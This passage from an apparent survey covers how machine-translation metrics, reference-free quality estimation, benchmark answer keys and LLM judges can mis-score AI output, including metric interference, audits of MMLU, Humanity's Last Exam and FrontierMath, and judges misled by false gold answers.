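Error counts also have a ceiling, since a translation cannot have fewer than zero errors. Under MQM, a flawless but dull translation therefore gets the same score as a brilliant one. Literary texts received the highest ESA scores in 2025, which surprised the organizers, who had not selected these texts for difficulty. But the organizers also suggest that annotators looking for errors may give high marks to a translation that loses the author's voice.

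In a small follow-up study, a translation researcher reread nine English–Serbian versions of 40 documents and marked both errors and especially idiomatic passages, which departed from the source's wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. Gemini made fewer errors than the human translator and got a higher overall score, as it had in the official evaluation. But about 4% of the words in the human translation were in idiomatic passages, compared with about 3.5% for Gemini and roughly 1% or less for most of the other systems.

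So the best system was more accurate but slightly less natural than the human translation. GemTrans, a system in the middle of the official ranking, had the largest share of idiomatic words, at 5.7%, but also many grammatical errors. When the researcher scored the translations by subtracting errors and adding idiomatic passages, Gemini was still first and the human translation third. This was one person's reading of one language pair, and a gap of half a percentage point could easily disappear with another reader.

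### Scoring a correction against the original

The correction test by Noh and colleagues, described earlier, measures how often a metric scores an expert's correction above the flawed machine translation that serves as the reference. The researchers also ran it on a metric of their own, RESUME, and on COMET-QE, the reference-free version of COMET:

| Metric | Correction scores higher |
|---|---|
| COMET | 1% |
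| BLEURT | 2% |
| BERTScore | 3% |
| MS-COMET-22 | 4% |
| UniTE | 7% |
| COMET-QE (no reference) | 54% |
| RESUME | 59% |

The test almost guarantees low values for the first five rates, because the correction has to outscore a copy of the reference. In a real evaluation, all the candidates differ from the reference, and a better one may still score higher than a worse one. The test confirms that the reference ceiling exists, but it doesn't measure how often the ceiling causes a metric to rank two systems wrongly.

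RESUME is designed to get around the ceiling. It estimates how much better or worse the candidate is than the reference, on a scale from −1 to 1, and adds this to the score from an existing metric. With the source s, reference r and candidate c, the total is

f(s, r, c) + λ · RESUME(s, r, c)

where f is the existing metric and λ sets how much the correction counts. Noh and colleagues used λ = 0.2 in their main experiments. If the candidate is better than the reference, the added term should be positive, and the total can exceed the score of a copy.

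Training data was hard to find. WMT has published many human ratings of machine translations, but hardly anyone has rated how much better a candidate is than its reference. The researchers therefore assumed that every reference was perfect and gave it a score of 1. One Czech translation of "What is your view of the match?" was rated 0.892, so its training target was 0.892 − 1 = −0.108.

Training only on such examples would have taught RESUME to always give negative scores, so the researchers also used each pair with the roles reversed. The machine translation became the reference, the human translation became the candidate, and the target became +0.108. Reversing a pair changes only the sign of its target, so a network that learned this pattern perfectly would give a copy of the reference a score of zero.

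This method fails when the human reference is worse than the machine translation. Suppose the reference deserves a score of 0.8 and the translation 0.9. The correct target for the translation is +0.1, but the assumption makes it −0.1, and the reversed pair then trains the network to score the worse text higher. Noh and colleagues defend the assumption for their own data, which dates from 2017 to 2020, before large language models entered the campaigns, but they agree that it should be re-examined for newer data. This limitation is serious because newer data contains the translations that RESUME is meant to recognize.

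The network may also partly learn to recognize human writing rather than quality, because every positive target belongs to a human-written candidate and every negative one to a machine-written candidate. The correction test cannot rule this out, because the better version in each pair is the one that a human edited.

A result of 59% is modest, since a coin toss would get 50% if the two versions always differ, and COMET-QE gets 54% without the reference. RESUME improves agreement with expert ratings, but mostly for weak metrics. On the 2022 ratings, it raised the average correlation from 0.117 to 0.232 for BLEU and from 0.312 to 0.326 for COMET. Much of BLEU's gain may come from adding a network trained on human ratings to a metric that only counts words.

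### Damaging the reference

Kim and colleagues kept the candidate translation the same, made the reference worse, and checked whether the scores changed. They damaged the references in seven ways, including typos, untranslated fragments, an extra sentence, a reversed negation and a changed name.

For five of the seven, the damage hardly affected the ranking of nine translation systems, with at most 2 of the 36 pairs changing places. Scores fell, but for all the systems. The trained metrics did worse with references in the wrong language, reversing three or four pairs.

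When the researchers replaced names in the reference, the average score on chrF, a metric that counts shared sequences of characters, rose by 43 points out of 100. This is the paper's most striking result, but it is probably an artifact, because changing a name should remove matches. The paper's own example suggests a cause. The source sentence, about a device that runs for about four hours on a full charge, contains no name, but the "changed" German reference includes the name Weber and is worded quite differently from the original reference. If the other altered references were also different translations, the scores reflect the new wording as well as the new names, so they don't show how metrics respond to a wrong name.

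A further test used naturally occurring errors. The English–German data for 2024 has two human references, so Kim and colleagues treated one as a candidate and scored it against the other. They kept the 288 segments where annotators had found no errors in the candidate. The reference was also error-free in 73 of these and flawed in the other 215. The average chrF score fell from 59.9 with a clean reference to 52.2 with a flawed one, and the metric's correlation with the MQM ratings fell from 0.14 to −0.16.

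There is only weak evidence that chrF began to favor the wrong translations once the reference contained errors, because a correlation of 0.14 over 73 segments is only about one standard error from zero. It is also unclear what chrF was correlated with. If the candidates contain no errors, they should all have the same MQM score, but a correlation requires scores that vary, and the paper doesn't explain where the variation comes from.

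The fall in the average score is easier to interpret, but it could also have occurred because the 215 segments are harder to translate or to score. A reference-free metric also gave these segments lower scores, and its drop, relative to the spread of its scores, was larger than chrF's. Kim and colleagues regard this test as support for their controlled experiments rather than as independent evidence.

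### Better references

Checking the references before using them can reduce these problems. In 2024 the WMT organizers had a language model look for errors in the human translations, and the Russian and Hindi ones got the worst scores. The agency that produced the Russian translation improved it, and it later ranked first. The Hindi agency insisted that its translation was flawless, but annotators later placed it in the third cluster. The check is not reliable for every language. In 2025 two language models gave the Icelandic reference one of the lowest average scores, yet annotators rated it far above every system.

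Adding more references helps less than expected. Freitag and colleagues obtained a second professional translation and had both versions paraphrased. BLEU's agreement with raters was 0.75 when it used all four texts, compared with 0.79 when it used one paraphrased reference. Two ordinary translations tend to share translationese. The paraphrases added few new matches, so they had little influence on the combined score.

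Choosing the higher-rated of the two ordinary translations for each sentence worked better. This raised the average accuracy rating to 92.8, from 85.3 and 86.7 for the separate translations, and raised BLEU's agreement with raters to 0.78. But selecting for accuracy did not remove the bias toward translationese, and scoring against the combined reference still ranked the three systems in the training comparison above in the wrong order.

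Freitag and colleagues proposed replacing the weak Chinese–English reference of 2023 with a synthetic one, assembled from the competing systems' own translations using the MQM ratings. Such a reference can be better than anything the agency delivered, but experts must first rate the systems, which automatic metrics are supposed to make unnecessary. A system also gets a perfect match wherever the reference uses its translation, unless evaluators exclude that system's sentences from the reference used to score it.

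All these methods raise the quality at which the reference becomes a problem, but the reference ceiling remains.

News summarization had the same problem with weak references. The standard datasets reuse published text as reference summaries. One uses the bullet points that accompanied articles on news sites, and another uses each article's opening sentence. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues found that raters preferred the best language models' summaries to these references. When the researchers paid freelance writers to summarize some of the articles, raters judged the writers' summaries and the best model's to be about equally good.

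## Machine translation: scoring without a reference

Reference-free metrics avoid the ceiling that a reference sets. Translation researchers call this kind of scoring quality estimation. They developed it to flag translations that a person should correct, but many now also use it to rank systems.

### How quality estimation works

Most quality-estimation metrics are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. COMET-QE, the reference-free version of COMET, predicts a rating from embeddings of the source and the candidate. Google trained MetricX-25, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), on ratings that WMT collected between 2015 and 2023.

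A prompted judge can also work without a reference. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its translation models, introduces a judge called TransRubric, which receives the source, the translation and a list of criteria. It lists each error with its type and severity, much as an MQM annotator would, and gives a score from 0 to 100.

Prism-src, an older metric, scores a candidate translation by the average log-probability that a translation model assigns to its words, given the source. These scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

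### Searching for the highest score

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue against measuring progress with such metrics. Their argument starts from how a translation system works. The system assigns scores to possible translations of a source s and outputs the highest-scoring one it can find. A reference-free metric f(s, c) also assigns a score to a source and a candidate c, so it can do the same job. The translation it would output is

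c* = the candidate c that maximizes f(s, c)

By definition, no other candidate scores higher:

f(s, c) ≤ f(s, c*)

This has the same form as the reference ceiling, with c* in place of the human reference. A system has no access to the human reference when it translates, but c* depends only on the source, so any developer who has the metric can search for it.

Deutsch and colleagues conclude that developers can raise their scores by searching better instead of building a better translator. They also conclude that systems score higher when their output resembles c*, and that the metric penalizes output better than c* for differing from it.

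Nobody can check every possible translation, but the researchers found that simple shortcuts work well on data from the 2019 WMT campaign. For Prism-src, the shortcut was to have the metric's own model translate the source. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover, and the word for hangover, "Kater", also means a tomcat. The model's version, in which he "has only one powerful cat", scored −0.4, higher than the correct human reference at −1.6. Another sentence uses the idiom "mit Mann und Maus", which means "with all means available". The literal "with man and mouse" scored −0.4 and the reference −4.8.

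The researchers used Facebook's 2019 system to produce a list of candidate translations and picked the one with the highest COMET-QE score, a method called reranking. From German to English, this raised the average score to 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best entry in the campaign.

To test for similarity bias, they used these high-scoring translations as references and measured how closely each system's output matched them with BERTScore. The BERTScore results correlated with the systems' Prism-src scores at 0.95 on average, and with their COMET-QE scores at 0.92.

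### What depends on human references being better

The formula shows that a highest-scoring translation, c*, exists, but it doesn't show that c* is bad. If a metric measured quality perfectly, c* would be the best possible translation, and searching for it would be an ideal way to translate. The search does harm only where the metric is wrong, as in the cat example.

The finding that developers can search for high scores still holds, because it doesn't depend on how good the references were. The search's effect on quality is less clear. Deutsch and colleagues considered new human ratings too expensive, so they used reference-based metrics, which often rated the optimized outputs as average or worse. But BLEURT, their main metric for translation, was one of the metrics that rarely scored an expert's correction above a flawed reference in Noh and colleagues' test, so it could have missed real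 improvements. The two mistranslations are better evidence, since anyone who knows German can check them, but they don't show how common such errors were.

The argument about similarity also holds up, although the correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Good translations of a sentence tend to resemble each other, so even an unbiased metric's scores would correlate with similarity to a good translation. An earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that Prism-src ranked systems too high because their translations resembled its own. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias can exist without having distorted those particular rankings.

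A more recent example suggests that a model may favor its own translations when it is the judge. *Hy-MT3* averages TransRubric scores from two judges, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The same model in its slower "thinking" mode came first among the translation systems on TransRubric's overall average, but fourth when a different model was the judge.

The claim that reference-free metrics are biased against human translations needs new evidence. Deutsch and colleagues thought it "very likely" that the references were better than the systems' output, so they counted it as a bias when a metric ranked the systems higher. From German to English, all but one of the 2019 systems outscored the reference on Prism-src, and it is unlikely that so many were better than a professional translator. By 2025, however, annotators were rating systems above the reference in many language pairs, so a metric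 that did the same could be right.

A fair test would compare how a metric ranks the human translation with how annotators rank it. Two language models gave the 2025 Icelandic reference low scores, although it was the annotators' clear favorite. This fits the claim, but the models may just evaluate Icelandic poorly.

The explanation Deutsch and colleagues suspect is still plausible. A metric's underlying model and the systems it scores often learn from similar data, so they may make the same mistakes and produce similar phrasing. COMET-QE showed less of the apparent bias than Prism-src, perhaps because its training data included ratings of human translations.

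Deutsch and colleagues recommend collecting more human references because reference-based metrics at least encourage human-like text, which they describe as the field's current goal. That reason doesn't apply if the goal is to translate better than humans. They also recommend using reference-free scores for diagnosis rather than as something to maximize, and this advice doesn't depend on whether humans or machines translate better.

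### Metric interference

Developers do maximize these scores. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls it metric interference when developers use the same metric, or related ones, both to build a system and to evaluate it.

In one experiment, they selected 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, either at random or by taking those that a reference-free metric scored highest. They trained the same small language model on each selection and tested it on translation from English to Chinese:

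| Training data selected by | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| COMETKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| XCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Filtering helped according to all three metrics. But each metric gives its highest score to the system trained on the data it selected, so the scores can't show which filter is best.

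The effect was stronger when a metric was used to choose the final translation. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a system generates several candidates, scores each one with a metric that uses the others as stand-in references, and outputs the candidate with the best average score. Reference-based metrics can therefore influence a system's output without a human reference, though less directly than reference-free ones. Choosing among 20 candidates with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38 but lowered chrF, a character-matching metric, from 43.23 to 39.75.

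chrF has its own reference ceiling, so a drop in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked at individual segments. When they compared a larger model with a smaller one, without using a metric to choose the translations, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for over 70% of segments. When they used COMET to choose the translations, segments with no change in chrF still gained almost two COMET points on average. COMET scores were similarly distorted relative to human ratings from WMT's 2024 campaign, where a system that used COMET for MBR decoding came first in every language pair by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings.

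The usual remedy is to evaluate with a different metric, but this only partly works. Choosing translations with BLEURT also distorted COMET scores, though less than choosing with COMET did. Most trained metrics are trained on similar data with similar networks, so they share some errors.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust:

1. Take translations by systems that did not use the affected metric, here COMET.
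2. Train a model to predict each translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics.
3. Apply the model to the system that did use COMET, and replace its actual COMET scores with the predictions.

If a translation's COMET score is high only because COMET selected it, the score predicted from the other metrics should be lower. Those metrics may be distorted too, but the researchers hope that combining many of them dilutes the bias.

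They tested the correction with soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which measures how well a metric ranks systems. For each pair of systems, a significance test gives one p-value based on the human ratings and another based on the metric. The pair contributes

1 − |p_human − p_metric|

For example, if the p-values are 0.02 and 0.40, the contribution is 0.62. SPA averages the contributions over all pairs, so a metric has to match the raters' confidence as well as their ranking.

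The correction raised SPA only slightly, from 0.8277 for uncorrected COMET to 0.8278, and from 0.6775 to 0.6846 in comparisons with the strongest systems. The best variant, which used only reference-based metrics as inputs and learned from all the other systems, reached 0.8656. The researchers chose this variant after comparing several on the same test data, so it may do less well on new data.

WMT faced the same problem. Its *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that automatic scores might favor systems that use metrics to choose their output, and that the human ranking would replace the automatic one. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues later removed the systems that might have been tuned to metrics. COMET's SPA rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely changed,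 from 0.789 to 0.786. If the removed systems had just been hard to rank, chrF's should have improved as well.

### The 2025 comparison of metrics

Lavie and colleagues compared dozens of metrics and judges with WMT's human ratings. At the system level they used SPA. At the segment level they took pairs of translations of the same source and counted how often the metric and the raters put them in the same order, including ties. These are some of the averages over the 14 language pairs with references:

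| Metric or judge | Sees the reference | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| TASER, based on OpenAI's o3 | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| TASER, based on OpenAI's o3 | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| MetricX-25 | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| MetricX-25 | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| COMET | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
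| YiSi-1 (embedding similarity) | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |

Large language models used as metrics without references ranked systems best, but simple reference-based metrics did better on individual segments. The organizers also included a control metric that uses only the translation, without the source or the reference. It scored 0.494 on segments, slightly above GPT-4.1.

Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain this result. The texts were harder and longer than in earlier years, there were fewer segments per language, and the languages were more varied. The scoring method may also have contributed. It treats small differences as ties, using a separate threshold for each metric, and a good threshold is harder to set for a judge that gives only round numbers. Such a judge can still rank systems well, because its errors on individual segments partly cancel out when averaged.

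By 2026 the judges were ahead on both levels. *Hy-MT3* reproduces results from that year's WMT comparison, in which Gemini 3.6 Flash, working without references, scored 0.736 on segments and 0.924 on systems, compared with 0.601 and 0.890 for chrF. The segment scores aren't comparable with those for 2025, because WMT switched to a measure that also accounts for the size of differences. According to WMT (2026), the references had also changed from translations written from scratch to edited machine translations or synthetic texts, so it is unclear how much of the reversal came from better judges.

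### How a flawed reference can help

A reference can help an evaluator tell candidates apart even when it is no better than they are. Suppose the reference for the hangover sentence were "He not ill, he only have hangover." Any competent system writes better English, yet the reference still makes it easy to see that "cat" is wrong. Its bad grammar lowers every candidate's similarity score but has little effect on which one scores highest. A judge that also sees the source can use the word "hangover" and ignore the grammar.

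In the 2025 results, TASER's segment score was 0.050 higher with the reference than without it. This overstates the benefit, because the version designed to use references also scored 0.035 higher on the two language pairs that had none. The two versions must therefore differ in some other way. The MetricX-25 results are probably a better guide. In those, the version with references scored 0.015 higher on segments and 0.046 higher on systems.

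How much a bad reference hurts depends on how heavily the metric relies on it. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs where the human reference had ranked alone at the top with pairs where it had ranked low, such as English–Russian and Czech–German. At the system level, chrF's agreement with raters was 0.152 lower in the second group, and COMET's was 0.043 lower. Several small language models that judged without references agreed with raters more in the second group, by up to 0.201. Their improvement must come from other differences between the groups, such as the languages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reference quality. Still, chrF did worse on language pairs that were apparently easier for some other judges.

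### When metrics agree with raters as well as people do

All these results treat human ratings as correct. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) asked how well human annotators would do on the same test. They used WMT data in which several groups had annotated the same translations. They took one group's MQM ratings as the gold standard and scored the other groups' ratings against it, as they would a metric's output.

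Metrics often matched or beat human annotators. For English–German in 2022, a reference-free version of MetricX scored 94.9% on SPA, and two other groups of MQM annotators scored 94.5% and 92.6%. All three were in the same statistical cluster. For English–Spanish in 2024, the reference-free CometKiwi-XXL scored 86.1%, while annotators using the simpler ESA protocol scored 80.1%. The additional MQM annotators consistently ranked near the top only in the 2020 data.

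Before metrics reached this level, closer agreement with the gold ratings was good evidence of a better metric. Now a metric that agrees with those ratings more closely than a human annotator does may be better at judging translations, or it may have learned the habits of the people who produced them. Proietti and colleagues mention a metric that reached exceptionally high agreement because its developers had optimized it to match those same raters. The gold ratings act as a reference that metrics are scored on matching, so a metric that is more accurate than the raters scores lower wherever it avoids their mistakes.

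*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) suggests how much the official ratings can miss. Highly skilled professional translators found 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, but WMT's annotators had marked only 21% of the errors that the professionals found. If a metric marked the same errors as the professionals, about four in five of its marks would count as false alarms when scored against WMT's annotations. Some of the extra marks may be matters of taste, but if most are real errors, scoring metrics by their agreement with WMT's annotators penalizes the more thorough ones. Two automatic systems found 33% to 44% of the errors that the professionals found, which is more than WMT's annotators did.

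Proietti and colleagues do not conclude that metrics have reached human parity. They give several reasons for caution:

- **The segment-level measure may be unfair to people.** It favors evaluators that can give any score on a continuous scale, while human ratings take only certain values.
- **Some annotations may be poor.** In the 2023 English–German data, most of the human groups were in the same statistical cluster as BLEU. Only 145 segments had ratings from every group, so the estimates are also uncertain.
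- **The test sets may be too easy.** A control metric that sees only the translation did as well as a group of ESA annotators at ranking systems. The translations may have differed mainly in fluency, so the test revealed little about whether a metric can detect a wrong meaning.

Metrics are also still much worse than people at locating errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the best automatic systems at WMT25 scored 9% to 13% on a measure of overlap with the errors that annotators marked, while human annotators scored 47%.

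Proietti and colleagues recommend testing metrics on harder texts and on material unlike the metrics' training data. They also suggest having several people annotate each translation until they reach a consensus. *Hy-MT3* describes a small test along these lines, in which experts revised the scores of ten annotators and averaged them to produce the gold scores. TransRubric agreed with the gold scores about which of two translations was better 59.9% of the time. The annotators agreed with them 54.7% of the time on average, even though the gold scores were based on the annotators' own.

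## Question answering: wrong answer keys and judges that are given them

A sentence has many good translations, but most test questions have only one or a few right answers, so an answer can be better than the reference only where the answer key is wrong or incomplete. Audits of well-known tests have found faults in 6% to 42% of the questions. The best models now make so few mistakes that these faults can account for much of the gap between their scores and a perfect one.

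*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong) sorts faulty questions into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading problems, such as a program that rejects "4.00" because the key contains "4". Auditors often count these together, so the error rate they report can be much higher than the share of wrong keys.

### Audits of MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), reviewers rechecked a sample of the questions and found errors in more than 9% of them. From this they estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. Virology was by far the worst subject they highlighted, with errors in more than 57% of its sampled questions and a wrong answer key for 30%.

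By early 2025 leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU. Faulty questions could account for more than half of the ten points lost by a model scoring 90%. But models also sometimes gained points from faulty questions by giving the same wrong answer as the key. *Are We Done with MMLU?* suggests that these models may have memorized the questions and answers during training.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, now with 2,500 questions from many academic fields. The research company FutureHouse checked its biology and chemistry questions against published research and concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers. The original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.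 Scale AI, one of the two organizations behind the test, then ran its own check and found an error rate of 18%.

The organizers probably raised the share of wrong answer keys by keeping only the submitted questions that leading models failed. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps the 190 correctly keyed questions that the model gets wrong. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys, because a correct answer to one of those counts as a failure. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%.

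Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, audited the whole test in two stages. The auditors work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models.

1. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several leading models also made eight attempts at each question, which showed where they sharply disagreed with the key. In-house experts weighed this evidence and approved 668 questions without changes.
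2. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to questions that were faulty but fixable. The in-house experts settled on a corrected version of 1,143 questions and labeled the remaining 689 as uncertain.

This does not mean that 1,832 keys were wrong. Some faults were in a question's wording or notation. The auditors also repaired questions only in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences, so a question in another field could be marked uncertain because of its subject.

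Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised test. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If those questions accounted for the whole gain, they would make up roughly a quarter of the test, in line with the two estimates for biology and chemistry.

Not every test is this unreliable. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) uses official Taiwanese exams, which often repeat questions. Among 31,312 groups of repeated questions, the official keys truly contradicted each other in only two. The keys are therefore consistent, but they could still be wrong, since examiners may reuse an old answer along with the question.

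### The revision of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, so checking every answer carefully requires a lot of specialist time.

In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that human reviewers would check them. The new version came out on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes:

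| Part of the test | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (research level) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

If a perfect model had lost a point for every fault in Tier 4, it would have scored 62% on the original version. The true maximum was probably higher, since a model may still reach the recorded answer when a problem is badly worded.

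Smaller corrections had already changed scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 Epoch corrected the grading of one Tier 4 problem and the wording of another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro got credit for both, worth about four percentage points on a set of 48 private problems. Epoch also found that several models had correctly answered a public problem as written, although its author had meant to ask something else.

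QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4. The best score at the tier's launch in July 2025 was about 5%. The revised tier has 41 private problems, so 97.6% means 40 correct answers. One more wrong key would lower such a model's score by 2.4 points, as much as its one remaining failure does. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

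Epoch has since extended this work to other tests. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) announced Benchmark Reviews, a program for auditing AI benchmarks and publishing the results.

### Finding errors by models' agreement

Auditors rarely have time to check every question, so they often start with those where strong models give the same answer and it differs from the key. If 12 models each picked one of three wrong options at random, they would all pick the same one only once in 177,147 times. Such agreement is therefore much more likely to reflect knowledge than chance.

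In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried this on 5,406 MMLU questions with 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Yue and Vance settled 63 of these using an earlier expert review. The key was wrong in all 63 and the models' answer was right in 61, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). One question was about a Chinese-made entertainment system imported into the United States. The keyed answer was that net exports and GDP would both fall, while the models answered that net exports would fall and GDP would stay the same.

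But the method also missed many errors. The expert review had already corrected 85 keys in the same set of questions, and for only 34 of these did all 12 models give the same answer and differ from the original key.

When models agree less completely on an answer, their agreement is weaker evidence that the key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. All 37 were marked wrong on the same 160 questions. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option, and in six of the seven the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But for most of the 160, the key was right.

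### How shared errors can corrupt a key

Models often pick the same wrong option. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models on MMStar, a test with questions about images. When two of them were both wrong, they chose the same option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with an expected 26% to 27% if their errors had been unrelated. The three models unanimously disagreed with the answer key on 8.9% of questions, but because models share errors, the paper calls these questions "candidates" for correction.

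Shared errors become more of a problem as questions get harder. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each question in several medical tests. On three standard tests, 13% to 22% of the unanimous answers disagreed with the key. On MedXpertQA, an expert-level test, 79% did. Some of those keys may be wrong, but probably not most of them. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that agreement among models is not a reliable check on truth because their errors are correlated.

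Suppose a hard test has 1,000 questions, 100 of them with wrong keys, and an auditor replaces the key whenever the models unanimously oppose it. The models unanimously give the right answer on 40 of the 100 questions with wrong keys, so the auditor corrects those keys. But the models also share a misconception on 5% of the other 900 questions, so the auditor replaces 45 correct keys with wrong ones.

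| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 100 | 105 |
| Wrong keys that match the models' shared answer | 0 | 45 |
| Change in every model's score | – | +8.5 points |

The auditor corrects 40 answers in the key and makes 45 others wrong, so the new key is slightly worse than the old one, but every model's score rises by 8.5 percentage points. A better model that did not share the misconception would now be marked wrong on those 45 questions. Higher scores after an audit are therefore weak evidence that the key has improved. The gain of 7 to 10 points on Humanity's Last Exam would look the same whether the revision made the key better or worse, and the case for that revision rests on the experts who made the final decisions.

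Letting models discuss a question before voting makes their agreement less informative. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), models answered medical questions before and after consulting each other. Across the three settings compared, the share of questions with a unanimous answer rose from 40–73% to 79–95%, and the share with a unanimous wrong answer rose from 5–15% to 21–26%. Auditors who use agreement to look for errors in an answer key should therefore collect each model's answer independently.

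The choice of which answers to check can also favor some models. For *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, researchers read answers that had been marked wrong and added the valid ones to the key. They first checked answers from a few models, then realized that this was unfair to the rest. Since the models had produced 18,866 different answers that were marked wrong, the researchers reviewed only those that occurred at least six times. This treats the models more equally, but a valid answer that only one exceptionally good model finds is the least likely to reach the threshold.

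Agreement can help choose which answer keys to check, but someone still has to check them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on a high-school statistics exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The researchers manually reviewed every question that at most one model got right. They found two wrong keys, and kept the keys for other questions that were just too hard for the models.

### Why a gold answer helps a judge

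A judge given the gold answer only has to decide whether the model's answer means the same thing. For example, it can match "about 4 × 10^30 kg" with "roughly two solar masses" even if it could not calculate the star's mass itself.

In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues tested how much reference answers help judges by comparing the judges' grades with experts' grades on difficult questions, many about business and finance. Without a correct reference, judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. Giving them references written by experts largely fixed the problem.

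The judge's instructions also affect what counts as a match. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests what models know about English and Kiswahili grammar and spelling. Three judges from different companies compared each short answer with a list of accepted answers and decided by majority vote. They were allowed to ignore differences in capital letters, hyphens and spaces, but had to reject synonyms. Any two judges agreed on 93% to 99% of the answers.

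High agreement of this kind shows that the judges apply the list consistently, but the list can still be incomplete. During development, Lelièvre and colleagues noticed that many models kept giving the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list. All three judges, following their instructions, would have marked down this correct answer.

### What judges do with a wrong gold answer

*Judging Against the Reference* tested 13 judges on four sets of factual questions by replacing correct reference answers with false ones. In a random swap, the replacement was another answer of the same type from the same set, so a question about a goalkeeper might get the name of someone who never played football. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a wrong answer that could pass for a right one, such as another famous goalkeeper.

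The judges then graded two answers to each question, one that matched the true gold answer and one that matched the false one. The experiment counted a grade as accurate if it followed from the gold answer on display, whether that was true or false. These are the results for SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Random swap: accuracy before → after | Plausible swap: accuracy before → after |
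|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

*Judging Against the Reference* attributes the failures to the judges' reliance on what they learned in training. It concludes that greater capacity does not help, since some larger Qwen models lost more accuracy than smaller ones. This holds for size, but the table contradicts it for capability in general. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four sets, and the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the ordinary version of the same size.

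The effect seems to come from training a model to reason, because asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not reliably reproduce it. On SciQ, step-by-step prompting increased GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 to 66.2 points for random swaps but reduced it from 22.0 to 17.8 for plausible ones. A more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced the random-swap loss to 34.1 points.

### Following the key or overriding it

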